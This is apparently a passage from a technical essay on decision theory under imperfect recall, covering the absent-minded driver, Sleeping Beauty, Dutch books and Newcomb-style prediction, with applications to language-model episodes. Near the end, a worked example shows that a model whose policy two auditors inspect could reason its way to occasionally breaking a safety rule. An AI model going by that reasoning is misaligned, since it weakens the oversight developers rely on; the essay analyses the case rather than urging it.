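The slope in p is (6q − 2)/(1 + q), which is again V′(q)/(1 + q). At q = 1 it is positive, so a driver who always continues has a reason to continue. At q = 0 it is negative, because a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at the next one and get 0 instead of 2. At q = 1/3 it is zero, so the driver is indifferent. So p = 0, p = 1/3 and p = 1 are all action-optimal, though their values from the bar are 2, 5/3 and 3.

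The middle policy, p = 1/3, is the worst one the driver could have, because V(p) reaches its minimum there. V is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum, so changing the action in one episode alone gains nothing at either point. The middle policy is also unstable. If the driver expects to continue with probability slightly above 1/3 at the other intersection, he prefers to continue for certain here, and if slightly below, he prefers to exit. The opposite happens around 2/3 in the original problem, where a driver who expects to continue too often at the other intersection has a reason to exit, which corrects the excess.

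"Always exit" is a more serious trap. Even if the motel were worth 3,000 instead of 3, a driver with that policy would have no reason to continue at any single intersection, since he would expect to exit at the next one. In the database example, suppose that switching the service over after stage one is worth 2, switching after stage two is worth 0, and leaving the old database in place is worth 3. If the model always switches, then switching is the right choice in each episode, given that the model would also switch in the next one. The task earns 2 every time, and changing the choice in a single episode cannot raise that to 3.

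Aumann and colleagues' second example is a road with three intersections, where the payoffs for the three exits and the end of the road are 7, 0, 22 and 2. From the bar, V(p) = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³. The best policy is to exit immediately, which pays 7, but p = 7/30 and p = 1/2 are also action-optimal. The table compares the action-optimal policies in each problem. The last column is the average payoff the driver expects when he is at an intersection and keeps to the policy.

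| Payoffs | Policy p that passes | V(p), judged from the bar | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 2, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 1/2 | 6.50 | 7.14 |

### Choosing among the policies that pass

On the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3, a driver who always exits may see that "always continue" would be better. But his choice at one intersection does not alter his choice at the other, and continuing only at this one would leave him worse off. Aumann and colleagues conclude that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. At that stage he picks the best of the policies that he would have no reason to depart from once on the road.

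Under this rule, the driver on the three-intersection road exits at once, even though the policy p = 1/2 looks better from an intersection (7.14 against 7). dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, finds this unconvincing. When different people play a coordination game, it is quite plausible that each will choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff, so dadadarren sees no reason why the driver, who is coordinating with himself, should settle for the lower one. To say that his absentmindedness prevents him from choosing the better one seems ad hoc to dadadarren, who concludes that probabilities of statements such as "I am at the first intersection" are not valid.

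JBlack, a commenter on the post, gave a less drastic answer. Like the 1.6 in the original problem, 7.14 is an average over visited intersections, while the driver collects his payoff once per drive. JBlack adds that the average over visits would be the right figure if a lottery assigned a separate person to each visited intersection and every one of them received the payoff. A single driver doesn't need that average to compare policies, which is a better explanation of why he should choose p = 0 than an appeal to what an absentminded person can coordinate.

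But if the driver chooses his plan using V, the action-stage calculation with H never changes the outcome. As dadadarren points out in the discussion, the best plan always passes the test, and the planner always chooses it. The test can reassure the driver that he will have no reason to abandon the plan on the road, but it can't help him find the plan. Wei Dai, in a forum post on the paper by Aumann and colleagues, asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute the plan at each intersection and carry it out. Whether an episode should do this is a separate question from whether the plan passes the test.

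For a language model, the planning stage is everything that happens before the episodes run, namely training and writing the instructions that every episode receives. The designer who sets the policy at this stage can compare the values 2, 5/3 and 3 directly. A training method that improves the shared policy by small steps could still stop at "always exit", because every small step away from it lowers V.

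### The other replies of 1997

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published several replies alongside the paradox, and the replies differed about what the driver is doing when he reviews his plan.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributed the paradox to the way Piccione and Rubinstein had drawn the tree. He argued that theorists can and should describe decision problems so that no information set contains two points on the same path. He proposed modelling the driver's problem as a game between two agents who act on the driver's behalf. Each agent has probability 1/2 of being the one at the first intersection, and neither learns the order. Each takes the other's behaviour as fixed, and there is no planning stage.

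If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability r, the expected payoff is

½p(4 − 3r) + ½r(4 − 3p).

Apart from the constant in front, this is the numerator of H(p, r), so each agent has the same best reply as Aumann and colleagues' driver. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is p = r = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. An agent is called on with probability (1 + r)/2. If he is not called, the other agent has exited first and the payoff is 0, so dividing the expected payoff by the probability of being called gives H(p, r). By Bayes' rule, an agent who has been called assigns probability 1/(1 + r) to being first, and he values the game at 8/5 when both play 2/3. The economist Barton Lipman noted at the time that the two replies agree in substance, though not in form.

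Gilboa's game has another kind of equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The payoff is 4 if the one who continues goes first and 0 otherwise. Each order is equally likely, so the average is 2, which is more than a single driver can get with any policy. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as evidence that the game does not faithfully describe the original problem. They also doubted that anyone on a highway thinks of himself as two selves who are equally likely to be called first. Two copies of one model fit Gilboa's description better, but if their inputs are identical, they have the same probability of exiting and so can't reach this equilibrium.

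In the two-agent version, nobody has to forget anything, so experimenters can run it with ordinary people. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Gilboa's model in the laboratory in 2002. Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi (2006) tried to induce absentmindedness in their subjects, which is harder.

Halpern kept the planning stage and assumed that the driver reviews his plan only at the first intersection. The value of a new policy is then V(p) again, so the driver keeps 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that assumption but were more impressed by the second half of Halpern's paper, which presents a language for stating what a decision maker knows about the policy he is following. An ordinary decision tree cannot represent this knowledge.

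Battigalli's test is slightly stricter than the one Aumann and colleagues use, because it lets the decision maker change both her present action and any later choices that her plan would never have reached. Suppose she can stop now for 1 or go on to a choice between 2 and 0. She plans to stop, and expects that if she did go on, she would choose 0. The plan is action-optimal, because going on would lead to 0. It fails Battigalli's test, because she can revise the choice that the plan never reaches, and going on is then worth 2. In general, Battigalli proved that a plan passes his test exactly when it is action-optimal under every way of filling in the choices it never reaches. The two tests coincide for the driver, because his plan leaves nothing unreached unless he always exits, and even then the second intersection belongs to the same information set as the first.

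### Adding an opponent

A decision maker with imperfect recall may also face other players, and the standard notion of equilibrium can then break down completely. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, give an example in which a driver is fleeing from a policeman. She cannot tell the two exits apart. He can wait at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit catches her if she leaves there. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her chance of escaping is

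p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards in p whenever q is above 0, so some deterministic policy is always better for her than a random one. But if she always exits, he waits at the exit, and if she always continues, he waits on the highway. Either way, she then wants to switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

Lambert and colleagues recover an equilibrium by extending the one-visit test to games with several players. At each visit, each self does the best it can, given its beliefs and everyone else's behaviour, including its twins'. They define four increasingly strict versions, modelled on four standard equilibrium concepts, and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind. When all the players have perfect recall, the new concepts reduce to the standard ones. The existence proof builds on Gilboa's idea and replaces the forgetful player with a set of agents.

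For the fleeing driver, the one-visit test gives an equilibrium in which she continues with probability 0.618 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. She escapes 38% of the time. Against the same policeman, she would escape 55% of the time if she always exited and 45% if she always continued. Her equilibrium policy gives her the lowest chance of escape against him, and it passes the test because that chance is flat at its minimum. The policy p = 1/3 passes for the same reason on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3. The weakest of the four versions also allows an equilibrium in which she always exits and he always waits for her at the first exit, because a single decision to continue would only take her to the camera.

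So the existence theorem guarantees a stable policy, but not a good one. Lambert and colleagues describe their concepts as one extreme, where a player forms expectations about her later decisions but controls only the present one, and they accept that other concepts may suit a player with more control better. They cite Rubinstein's password game as a case where the one-visit test keeps an equilibrium that one could call unrealistic.

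### Is a change now evidence about the other episodes?

Piccione and Rubinstein did not dispute the mathematics of the reply, much of which they had published themselves, but they objected to Aumann and colleagues' claim that its approach was the only correct one. Aumann and colleagues thought that a driver who expects to control his action at a later intersection believes in a kind of wizardry. They allowed that one can imagine situations in which their premises fail, but complained that nobody had yet described one in which a paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that this demand was unfair, because the barber paradox is still a puzzle even though nobody can produce a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves.

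Their main counterargument responds to the reply's description of control over future behaviour as "a mysterious psychic process". They ask what process lets the driver believe that departing from his policy now is a one-off event and no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The question is awkward for Aumann and colleagues because their second premise is that whatever reasoning applies at one intersection applies at the other. Yet when the driver considers a departure, they hold his behaviour at the other intersection fixed.

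A game theorist would answer that any equilibrium works this way. The identical reasoning determines the driver's policy, and the hypothetical departure is used only to check whether he has a reason to leave it. An action-optimal policy gives him no such reason, so the departure never happens and can't be evidence of anything. That is a fair answer for a driver who is already following the best plan, but it is less satisfactory for the driver who always exits on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3. If he took his decision to continue as a sign that he would also continue at the other intersection, he would expect 3 from it instead of 0, and he would continue. The two sides disagree here about causal and evidential decision theory, although neither used those names.

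The question also raises a problem for the calculation that produced the paradox. If identical circumstances make the driver's present choice evidence about what he does at the next intersection, they also make it evidence about what he did at the previous one, yet the calculation holds his behaviour there fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein regarded full control over later visits and no control over them as extremes, each with some intuitive appeal. They agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed would remain mysterious without satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

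For a language model, at least part of that algorithm is known. If the model's policy for an input is to continue with probability 2/3, each episode's draw is independent of the others, so an episode that knew its own probabilities would learn nothing about the other episodes from its own action. But a model usually doesn't know its probabilities. When an episode reasons its way to "exit", that is some evidence that its weights and input make this conclusion likely, and the other episodes have the same weights and input. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reasoning is also sampled and could have gone differently, but it applies equally to past and future episodes.

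## Sleeping Beauty and the probability of being in each episode

So far, the driver has calculated the probability that he is at the first intersection by counting visits. If he continues with probability q, this gives 1/(1 + q), and the proof that the best plan always passes the one-episode test depends on it. Philosophers have debated whether this probability is right, mostly through a simpler problem in which a coin, rather than the decision maker, determines the number of episodes.

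### One run or two

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, then runs a model once on heads or twice on tails, with the same input each time. The input describes this setup, so in each run the model knows everything about it except how the coin landed and, if it landed tails, which of the two runs this is. What probability should the model assign to heads during a run?

This is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. In his version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss the coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday.

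Elga argues that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so those two awakenings are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally probable, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and heads on a fair toss that has yet to happen has a probability of 1/2. The three possible awakenings therefore each have a probability of 1/3, and only one of them goes with heads. Counting awakenings gives the same figure, since in 1,000 repetitions Beauty wakes about 500 times when the coin lands heads and about 1,000 times when it lands tails.

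David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake at least once without knowing the day, so waking gives her no reason to change it. Lewis accepted an odd consequence of this view. If heads has probability 1/2 and each awakening after tails has 1/4, then learning that it is Monday rules out one of the tails awakenings and raises heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Philosophers known as double halfers agree with Lewis's first answer but keep heads at 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

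### Two rules for dividing belief

Both positions are special cases of general rules. Take an information set X, and let P(h) be the probability that the task reaches episode h under the policy. Under *thirding*, the model's belief that it is in episode h is

P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over all episodes h′ in X).

The denominator is the expected number of episodes in X, which can be greater than 1. For Beauty, it is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, so each awakening has probability (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

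*Double halfing* takes each complete course of events z, with probability P(z), and splits P(z) equally among the K(z) episodes in which z passes through the information set X. The belief in being in episode h is the sum of the shares h receives, divided by the total probability of the courses that pass through X. In Sleeping Beauty, the one awakening after heads gets 1/2, and the two after tails get 1/4 each. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her information set shrinks to one awakening on each course, and applying the rule again gives 1/2 to each. Lewis instead keeps the old shares and rescales them, which gives 2/3 for heads.

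For a driver who continues with probability q, thirding gives a probability of 1/(1 + q) of being at the first intersection. Double halfing gives 1 − q/2, because drives that end at the first exit contribute 1 − q to the first intersection, and the remaining drives, with total probability q, contribute q/2 to each intersection. With q = 2/3, thirding gives 0.60 and double halfing gives 0.67.

Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules three years before Elga's article, and one of their examples has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. They called beliefs "consistent" if they follow the thirding rule and "Z-consistent" if they follow the double-halfing rule. They used consistent beliefs in their paper but found Z-consistent beliefs reasonable too, and had no firm view about which was right. The rules differ only when a course of events can pass through an information set more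 than once, since otherwise K(z) is always 1.

This makes double halfing sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty also sees a piece of paper when she wakes. A second coin decides whether the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Three of the four equally likely results of the two coins include an awakening with red paper, and the original coin lands heads in only one of those three. Each of the three includes exactly one red awakening, so if Beauty sees red, double halfing now gives heads 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees blue, so she can predict on Sunday that her belief in heads will fall, whatever she sees. Thirding gives 1/3 with or without the paper.

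Conitzer (2015) reports in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Rachael Briggs counted this instability against halfing. John Pittard has proposed looking for another version of halfing. One candidate treats the present awakening as a random pick from those that actually occur, which keeps the probability of heads at 1/2. But anyone who uses the standard rule can't defend it by saying that Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin, because the colour of the paper isn't relevant to the coin either.

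Suppose the program puts a long random request number in each input, so that two runs almost never share a number. Any particular number is twice as likely to appear after tails, when the model runs twice, as after heads, when it runs once. A double halfer model that reads the number therefore gives heads a probability of 1/3, whereas it would give 1/2 without the number.

### A bet in every run

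An agent that has to act can more usefully ask what each belief makes it do. Suppose that in every run the model can accept or refuse a bet that wins x if the coin landed tails and loses y if it landed heads. A model that always accepts wins 2x after tails, because it accepts in both runs, and loses y after heads. Always accepting is therefore worth (2x − y)/2 on average, so a planner would choose it when 2x exceeds y.

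During a run, a thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it follows causal decision theory, it counts only the current bet, which is worth (2/3)x − (1/3)y. This is positive when 2x exceeds y, the same condition under which the planner would accept. An evidential double halfer gives tails a probability of only 1/2, but it treats accepting now as evidence that it also accepts in the other run, so it expects to win 2x after tails. It values accepting at (1/2)(2x) − (1/2)y, which is also positive when 2x exceeds y.

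The other two combinations make opposite mistakes. An evidential thirder counts the second run twice, once in the higher probability of tails and once in the doubled winnings, so it accepts when 4x exceeds y. If x is 1 and y is 3, it expects to gain 1/3 by accepting, but always accepting loses an average of 1/2 per coin toss. A causal halfer doesn't count the second run at all, so it accepts only when x exceeds y. If x is 2 and y is 3, it expects to lose 1/2 by accepting, so it refuses, although always accepting would gain an average of 1/2 per toss.

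The planner and the causal thirder agree on much more than this bet. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) proves that they agree on every "additive" task, meaning one in which the model's actions don't affect how many episodes there are or what inputs they have, and each action's effect on the payoff doesn't depend on the other actions. As with the driver, a thirder's beliefs are the planner's probabilities divided by the expected number of episodes with the current input. In an additive task, that number is the same for every action, so the thirder and the planner rank the actions in the same order. The earlier result about a fixed number of episodes is a special case.

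### The driver and the passenger

The driver's task is not additive, because if he exits at the first intersection, he never reaches the second. The four combinations still follow the same pattern. The causal thirder uses the calculation by Aumann and colleagues and continues with probability 2/3. The evidential double halfer keeps the original probability of each kind of drive and assumes that any change in p applies at both intersections. He is then maximizing V(p), so he also arrives at 2/3.

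An evidential thirder also varies p at both intersections, but gives double weight to drives that reach the second one. The value he maximizes is

2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p).

Its derivative is zero where 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so p = √(7/3) − 1 ≈ 0.53. Dividing by 1 + p, the expected number of visits, makes low values of p look better than they are.

The causal halfer errs the other way. With the belief 1 − q/2 that he is at the first intersection, his expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is

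(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − (q/2)(3) = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q².

The driver values continuing and exiting equally when his planned probability of continuing, q, is about 0.74. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3, then at an intersection he would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he would want to continue more often.

The forgetful passenger example from Aumann and colleagues shows the same errors in terms of money. The passenger is offered a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At $30, the ticket is a bad buy at the start of the trip but a good one on the road. A passenger who buys one at every intersection breaks even on average at a price of $33.33.

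A causal thirder and an evidential double halfer would both pay up to that price. A causal halfer keeps the chance of passing both exits at 1/4, so he would pay at most $25 and turn down the $30 ticket. An evidential thirder would pay up to $40, so he would buy at $35 and lose an average of $2.50 per trip.

The table compares the four combinations. The figures are calculated from the formulas above.

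| Beliefs | Decision theory | Accepts the bet on tails when | Driver's p | V(p) | Passenger's highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 2x > y | 0.67 | 1.333 | $33.33 |
| Double halfing | Evidential | 2x > y | 0.67 | 1.333 | $33.33 |
| Thirding | Evidential | 4x > y | 0.53 | 1.275 | $40 |
| Double halfing | Causal | x > y | 0.74 | 1.316 | $25 |

Conitzer notes that Wolfgang Schwarz's work on the absent-minded driver also supports pairing thirding with causal decision theory and halfing with evidential decision theory. Tewolde and colleagues study these two pairings for the same reason in their 2023 article. A planning-optimal policy passes the test under both pairings, though it can be hard to compute.

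The two pairings are not equivalent, however. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) that the evidential test requires the best possible policy at each information set, given what happens at the others. The causal test requires only that the expected payoff not slope upwards towards any other action, which can be true even at a minimum. A driver who always exits on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3 therefore passes the causal test but fails the evidential one. Even the evidential test allows the inferior plan in the password problem, where the two entries are separate information sets.

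Aumann and colleagues also give a second example, of a passenger who is forgetful but not absentminded. At the start, the probability that the car will reach a certain destination is 1/3, but the passenger knows that it will rise to 1/2 on the way. Three equally likely routes would produce these numbers if one passed a church, another passed a mill, and the third passed both and was the only one leading to the destination. On seeing the church, the passenger thinks the first and third routes equally likely, since he can't remember whether he has already seen the mill. At the mill, he thinks the same of the second and third routes. No route passes either landmark twice, so double halfers and thirders agree that the probability of the third route rises to 1/2. Forgetting can therefore cause a predictable change in belief under either rule.

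### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers often test beliefs with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein came close to constructing one with "a sort of 'money pump'" against Z-consistent beliefs. At every awakening, Beauty can accept a deal that gains $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A causal halfer expects to gain 5 cents from the deal, so she accepts each time. She gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 over two awakenings on tails, for an average loss of 45 cents.

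Christopher Hitchcock showed in 2004 that adding a bet on Sunday makes this kind of loss certain. The Sunday bet costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, Beauty can buy another bet, which costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. If she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, she considers all these bets fair and would want them if the payouts were slightly better. After heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and gains 10 on the other, for a net loss of 5. After tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

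Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that an evidential halfer avoids this loss. She expects that if she buys the second bet now, she also buys it at any other awakening, so she compares a gain of 10 after heads with a loss of 20 after tails and refuses. They proposed another Dutch book, in which the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday before offering the bet. It works against halfers of Lewis's kind, whichever decision theory they follow. For example, once told that it is Monday, such a halfer gives heads probability 2/3, so she would consider 20 a fair price for a bet that pays 30 on heads. If she buys both this bet and Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses 5 however the coin lands. A double halfer refuses the Monday bet because she still gives heads probability 1/2.

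Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in variants of it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) relies on this kind of immunity to defend halfing. It concedes that Hitchcock's Dutch book works against causal halfers, but argues that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem, because Beauty should expect to make the same choice at each awakening.

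Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer's Dutch book drops that assumption and works against evidential reasoners, whether they are halfers or thirders. In a version with model runs, a program runs a model on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a colour in each input. One coin toss determines whether Monday's colour is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's is grey or the opposite of Monday's. The four equally likely sequences are white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey. If the model sees white, three sequences remain, and each contains white exactly once, so halfers and thirders both give each a probability of 1/3.

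Before the runs, the model can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin comes up grey. Its average payout is 21, so the model buys it. In every white or black run, the model can also buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". A causal reasoner refuses this bet because its average payout is (2/3)(33) = 22. An evidential reasoner in a white run expects to make the same choice in a black run, since the same reasoning applies there. There is a 2/3 chance of two such runs, which together gain 18, and a 1/3 chance of only one, which loses 24, so buying gains 4 on average. It therefore buys the bet every time and, counting the first bet, loses 2 overall however the coins land.

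The policy of buying the later bet loses 3 on average when judged beforehand. The model's mistake in the white run is to count a black run's choice without counting all the cases in which that choice matters. Seeing white rules out black then grey, the only sequence in which a black run's bet loses money.

The same thing can happen to the evidential double halfer who does well in the coin-toss bet, if each run's input includes a random request number. The number lowers the agent's belief in heads to 1/3. If the agent still treats its choice as evidence about the run with the other number, it accepts when 4x exceeds y, as the evidential thirder does. It keeps the right threshold only if it treats its choice as evidence only about runs with exactly the same input. That restriction is hard to justify for a language model, because two prompts that differ only in a request number will usually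 lead to much the same reasoning.

Such books exist for the driver too. If he continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection, his drive has a 2/3 chance of getting past the first exit. Before leaving, he can accept a bet that wins 10 if it does and loses 20 if it doesn't. At each intersection, he can accept another that loses 7.5 if the drive gets past the first exit and wins 15 if it doesn't. A causal halfer keeps the probability at 2/3 and considers all of these bets fair. If he accepts them, he loses 5 either way, because he takes the second bet twice whenever the drive gets past the first exit. A thirder at an intersection puts the probability at 4/5, so he refuses the second bet.

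This is an argument for thirding, but not for continuing with probability 0.53. That policy requires both thirding and the assumption that the driver changes his behaviour at both intersections, whereas the book applies to a driver who judges one bet at a time. A thirder who judged the bets evidentially would also be open to a sure loss. Suppose he can accept a bet at each intersection that wins 1 if the drive gets past the first exit and loses 6 if it doesn't. He expects (4/5)(2) − (1/5)(6) = 0.4 from accepting at every intersection he reaches. Before leaving, he also accepts a fair bet that loses 2.5 if the drive gets past the first exit and wins 5 if it doesn't. He then loses 0.5 in total if he gets past the first exit and 1 if he doesn't.

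### Whether good decisions show that a belief is right

The case for thirding in these examples assumes that a belief is correct if acting on it pays. James Shaw used the same assumption in 2013 to argue for halfing. In his game, Beauty presses Left or Right at each awakening and may not randomize. After heads she wakes once, and gets $400 for Left or $200 for Right. After tails she wakes four times, and gets $100 if she always presses Left or $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses Left on some days and Right on others, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday.

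Always pressing Left is worth $250, and always pressing Right is worth $200. But a thirder gives heads a probability of only 1/5. If she follows causal decision theory and assumes that she presses the same button on all the other days, Right is worth $20 more than Left, whichever button that is. If she follows evidential decision theory, she values Left at $160 and Right at $200. Shaw concluded that the thirder gets the case wrong and the halfer gets it right.

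Conitzer replied with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes exactly three times and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Halfers and thirders agree that each day has a probability of 1/3. If a causal reasoner assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days, she gains $100 by pressing Right today, whether that button is Left or Right. So she presses Right every time and gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. The difficulty is in coordinating the three choices, not in her beliefs about the day, which nobody disputes.

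In a further version, Beauty plays this game with probability 99% and otherwise gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would always press Left and earn more than if she had them right. Conitzer concludes that payoffs are an unreliable guide to which beliefs are correct, except perhaps in additive tasks, and he doesn't claim that payoffs settle the question even there.

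Much of the causal thirder's trouble in both games comes from the ban on random choice. In Shaw's game, the best random policy presses Left with probability 0.91, is worth about $252, and passes the causal thirder's test. In Conitzer's game without a coin, the best random policy presses Right with probability 0.15, is worth about $221, and also passes. But always pressing Right passes in both games too, so a causal thirder who can randomize may still end up with that inferior policy. Someone choosing rules for an AI model can leave open which belief rule is correct, as long as the belief rule and the decision theory fit each other.

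### When others predict or copy the model

Besides its behaviour in other runs, the model's policy can affect how it behaves in a laboratory's simulation before deployment and what another AI system predicts it will do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal reasoner can still reach the planning-optimal policy in such cases if it has suitable beliefs about where it might be.

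They start from Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since her choice can't change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, which is also the best policy when judged beforehand.

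Now suppose the predictor works by running a copy of her and seeing what it does. She can't tell whether she is the copy. If she is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. If each possibility has probability 1/2, taking only the opaque box is better on average by (1/2)($1,000,000) − (1/2)($1,000) = $499,500, so a causal reasoner now does that.

A less accurate predictor turns this into the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and follows the copy's choice on tails. Its prediction is then right 75% of the time. There is one run after heads and two after tails, so a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the copy and a halfer assigns 1/4. Both take one box when the prize is a million dollars, but they can disagree when the prize M is smaller. The planner takes one box when 0.75M exceeds 0.25M + 1,000, which means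 M is above $2,000. A causal thirder takes one box when M/3 exceeds (2/3)(1,000), which gives the same threshold. A causal halfer needs M/4 to exceed (3/4)(1,000), so it takes both boxes when M is between $2,000 and $3,000, which earns less on average than taking one box.

Cooper and colleagues describe the general case with a *dependence function* F, where the other party follows the policy F(p) if the model's policy is p. Some dependence functions match what would happen if the other party ran several copies of the model and applied a fixed rule to their actions. The model can then include those imaginary runs among the episodes it might be in, use thirding, and rely on Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem. This is possible exactly when F can be written as a polynomial without negative coefficients.

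In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if, at each choice, she ran three copies of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six copies and one original, so by thirding, Dorothea would assign probability 1/7 to being the original.

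A causal Dorothea with this belief has three policies that pass the test. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is planning-optimal and worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 also passes, though it is the worst policy available and worth only about 1.68. As on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3, a policy can pass either because its value is flat at that probability or because the probability is at an end of its range and the value can't rise any further.

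The rule that Cooper and colleagues call *Generalised Generalised Thirding* does not use the imaginary copies. It requires only that F be differentiable, meaning that F changes smoothly as the policy changes. For each other party, the rule uses a weight ρ and a function τ that assigns a response to each of the model's actions. They are chosen so that when the model's policy moves a small step towards an action a, the other party's policy moves ρ times that step towards τ(a). The model's belief that it is in a given situation is then proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that the situation occurs. When the model imagines being the other party, it assumes that choosing a produces the response τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ is 1 and τ(a) is a, so the rule reduces to ordinary thirding.

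For the 75% predictor, one can set ρ to 1 and let τ fill the box with probability 0.75 if the model takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. The model then assigns probability 1/2 to being the predictor, but its choice there changes the probability that the box is filled by only 1/2. Taking one box is better when (1/2)(1/2)M exceeds (1/2)(1,000), so again when M is above $2,000.

Cooper and colleagues prove that with any differentiable F, a policy passes the causal test under this rule exactly when the payoff the planner expects doesn't slope upwards from that policy towards any action. Every planning-optimal policy therefore passes. But the beliefs involved are unusual. The probability of being the predictor was 1/3 in one calculation and 1/2 in the other, yet the behaviour was the same, and for every problem infinitely many sets of weights work. The model may also have to give some probability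 to being a party whose situation visibly differs from its own, such as a twin with shoes of another colour. These numbers are easier to see as a way of making a causal calculation come out right than as beliefs about where one is.

Their results also assume that all the parties make independent random draws once the policies are fixed, and they show that this assumption can't be dropped. Copies of a model whose random number generators start from the same state violate it.

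The approach can fail completely if F is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one such problem, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs lets a causal reasoner keep the planning-optimal policy. A reasonable theory here must meet two conditions. If an exact copy of the model may exist, the model must give some probability to being that copy, and must believe that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take it. The model must also give no probability to situations that can't occur under its policy.

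For example, suppose two auditors can read a model's exact policy, and each approves the model only if it follows a safety rule with probability exactly 1. If both object, the developer withdraws the model, for a payoff of 0. Otherwise, following the rule is worth 2 and breaking it is worth 3. The best policy is always to follow the rule, since even a tiny chance of breaking it would make both auditors object. But a causal reasoner with this policy would see a reason to break the rule. If it is the model, breaking the rule gains 1. If it is one of the auditors, its choice would matter only if the other auditor objected, which never happens under this policy. So breaking the rule looks better whatever probabilities the reasoner gives to these two situations.

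The conflict would disappear if each auditor's chance of objecting rose gradually as the model became less reliable. The chance that both objected would then grow with the square of the model's probability of breaking the rule, while the gain from breaking it would grow in direct proportion. For small probabilities the gain would outweigh the risk of both objecting, so the planner would also choose to break the rule occasionally.

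## Randomized policies and how a model can carry them out

The driver does best if he continues with probability 2/3, so he needs a way to randomize at every intersection. Isbell's result implies that he would not need to randomize if he were not absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that on any decision tree with absentmindedness there are payoffs for which a random policy beats every deterministic one.

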